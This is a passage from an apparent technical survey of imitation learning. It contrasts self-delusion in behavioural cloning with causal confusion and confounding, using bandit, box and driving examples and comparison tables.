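In repeated rounds, the forecast can affect the reward only if the hidden variable stays the same for long enough. If somebody moves the prize at random before every round, knowing where it was last time is useless, and the imitator wins half the time whether it conditions or intervenes. Swamy and colleagues limit their analysis to contexts that last for a whole episode for a similar reason. If the context keeps changing and each value leaves evidence for only one step, the imitator can't use the history to infer the current value.

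Suppose that in the highway example, the hidden coin U, which determines the driver's action, keeps its value for a whole drive, and the clone receives its own earlier actions as input. The driver repeats the same action throughout each recorded drive, so the clone picks its first action at random and then repeats it. It earns the full reward in half of its drives and nothing in the others. A clone without a history makes a new random choice at each step and earns about half the reward in every drive. The average reward is ½ in both cases because neither clone's input reveals U.

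If the clone could also see the reward after each step, a policy that treats its actions as interventions could work out U from the first result and earn the full reward from then on.

With noisy feedback, a model that conditions can keep a false belief, as it did in the bandit. A two-box version of the game that Swamy and colleagues simulated shows how much this reduces reward. The prize stays in the same box throughout, and the expert opens that box 90% of the time. After each pick, a signal indicates with 80% accuracy whether the box was the right one.

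Suppose the model picks box 1 at random and the signal indicates that this was wrong. A model that conditions on its own pick still favours box 1, because it gives the pick more weight than the signal.

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 after the bad signal | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Probability of picking box 1 again | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Probability of picking the right box in round 2, over all first rounds | 0.57 | 0.64 |

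The gap can grow over time. In some games, a model that conditions on its own actions becomes more and more certain of the wrong box, never recovers, and opens the right box only 10% of the time. A model that treats its actions as interventions learns only from the signals, so it eventually finds the prize and matches the expert's 90%. Both models start with the same information missing, so the permanent loss is due to self-delusion.

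### Why a common framework does not settle the question

Shao and colleagues present earlier problems, including self-delusion, as special cases of the framework behind their algorithm DML-IL. The framework covers both information that only the expert has and noise that even the expert doesn't see.

Their placement of self-delusion in this scheme is doubtful. In the thesis, Shao assigns Ortega and colleagues' hidden variable to the noise that the expert doesn't see, but Ortega and colleagues' expert knows where the prize is or which arm is best. Also, Shao's noise must become independent of its earlier values after a certain number of steps, whereas the best arm stays the same for the whole game. Elsewhere, the thesis places Vuorio and colleagues' hidden variable among the things only the expert sees, although one of Vuorio and colleagues' experiments uses the same bandit as Ortega and colleagues.

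This is more than a labelling problem. If θ is private information and there is no other noise, the policy that DML-IL aims for is

E[aₜ | hₜ]

where hₜ is the history of states and actions. That is the same as cloning from histories. In the recordings, the expert's past actions are evidence about θ, so a policy fitted in this way also counts its own past actions as evidence once it is in control. It would therefore be subject to self-delusion. Shao does note that learning an interventional policy resolves the delusion, but removing noise with an instrument is a different operation.

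Swamy and colleagues describe a dilemma for an imitator that lacks the context. It needs its history to infer the context, but if it learns from recordings alone, using the history can teach it to repeat its own past actions. So a causal graph that includes every hidden variable can represent both problems without providing one solution to both.

### Brake lights and repeated actions

The brake light is a borderline case because the clone's own action affects what it observes next. When the clone brakes, the light comes on, and the clone keeps braking. This resembles a model that treats its own action as evidence.

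On a clear day, however, the camera shows the pedestrian, and the driver's response depends on nothing else. Once the model has the pedestrian as an input, its earlier braking adds no information, whether it conditions on that braking or treats it as an intervention. On Ortega and colleagues' account, there should then be no self-delusion, but a clone trained on limited recordings can still follow the light. Swamy and colleagues accordingly attribute de Haan and colleagues' problem to changed conditions between training and use rather than to missing information. Zhang and colleagues also set apart work in which the imitator observes everything the expert used.

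Shao and colleagues instead model the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light. They acknowledge that the works they describe assume the imitator's observations already contain this hazard. The hazard also doesn't fit their category of noise hidden from the expert, since the driver brakes because of it.

The brake light example would become a case of self-delusion in fog, if the driver could still see pedestrians but the camera couldn't. The light would then be the best available evidence in the recordings that somebody is in the road, and a model should use it when the driver is in control. But if the model itself brakes for no particular reason, the light comes on and the model infers a pedestrian. Treating the braking as an intervention prevents this, because the model's own action then fully explains the light.

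The same distinction applies to policies that copy the previous action. Wen and colleagues classify this copying as a form of causal confusion. Swamy and colleagues connect it with missing context. They cite driving studies in which policies given a history repeated their steering, braking or acceleration, and equate this behaviour with what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

Both problems can make a policy repeat its actions. Under observational confounding, a policy can keep waiting at a green light because it was waiting a moment ago, even though it can see the light. In self-delusion, a policy that keeps pulling the same arm may be treating its own earlier pulls as evidence that the arm is the right one, which would be a correct inference if the expert had made those pulls.

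In a simulator, an engineer could tell the two problems apart by training a second policy that also receives the hidden variable. If the repetition stops, the first policy was probably inferring that variable from its own actions. If it continues, the second policy is using its previous action as a shortcut. More varied recordings could help with the shortcut but would not stop the false inference while the expert's choices still depend on the hidden variable.

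The distinction also affects how far to trust remedies that use only recordings. In Swamy and colleagues' analysis, a policy has to interact with the environment during training to reliably avoid repeating itself, so they argue that it is hard to give strong guarantees for methods like Wen and colleagues'. That argument is strongest when the imitator has to discover a hidden context. If the observations already contain everything the expert used, enough varied recordings can in principle identify the right policy.

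The table compares self-delusion with the three forms of observational confounding.

| Form | What is hidden from the imitator | When the error enters | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on correlates | Nothing it needs | In training, though it shows only when the correlate's link with the right action changes | Data in which that link varies, combined with an invariance penalty, trial runs or expert queries |
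| Covariates only the expert saw | Something the expert acted on | With the imitator's first action | Inputs that block the hidden path; if there are none, the missing information itself |
| Noise hidden from both | A disturbance that affects states and actions | In training, as a wrong response to the state | A valid instrument, such as an older state |
| Self-delusion | Something the expert acted on | After the imitator's first action, when it counts that action as evidence | Treating its own actions as interventions, through counterfactual teaching or training on its own runs |
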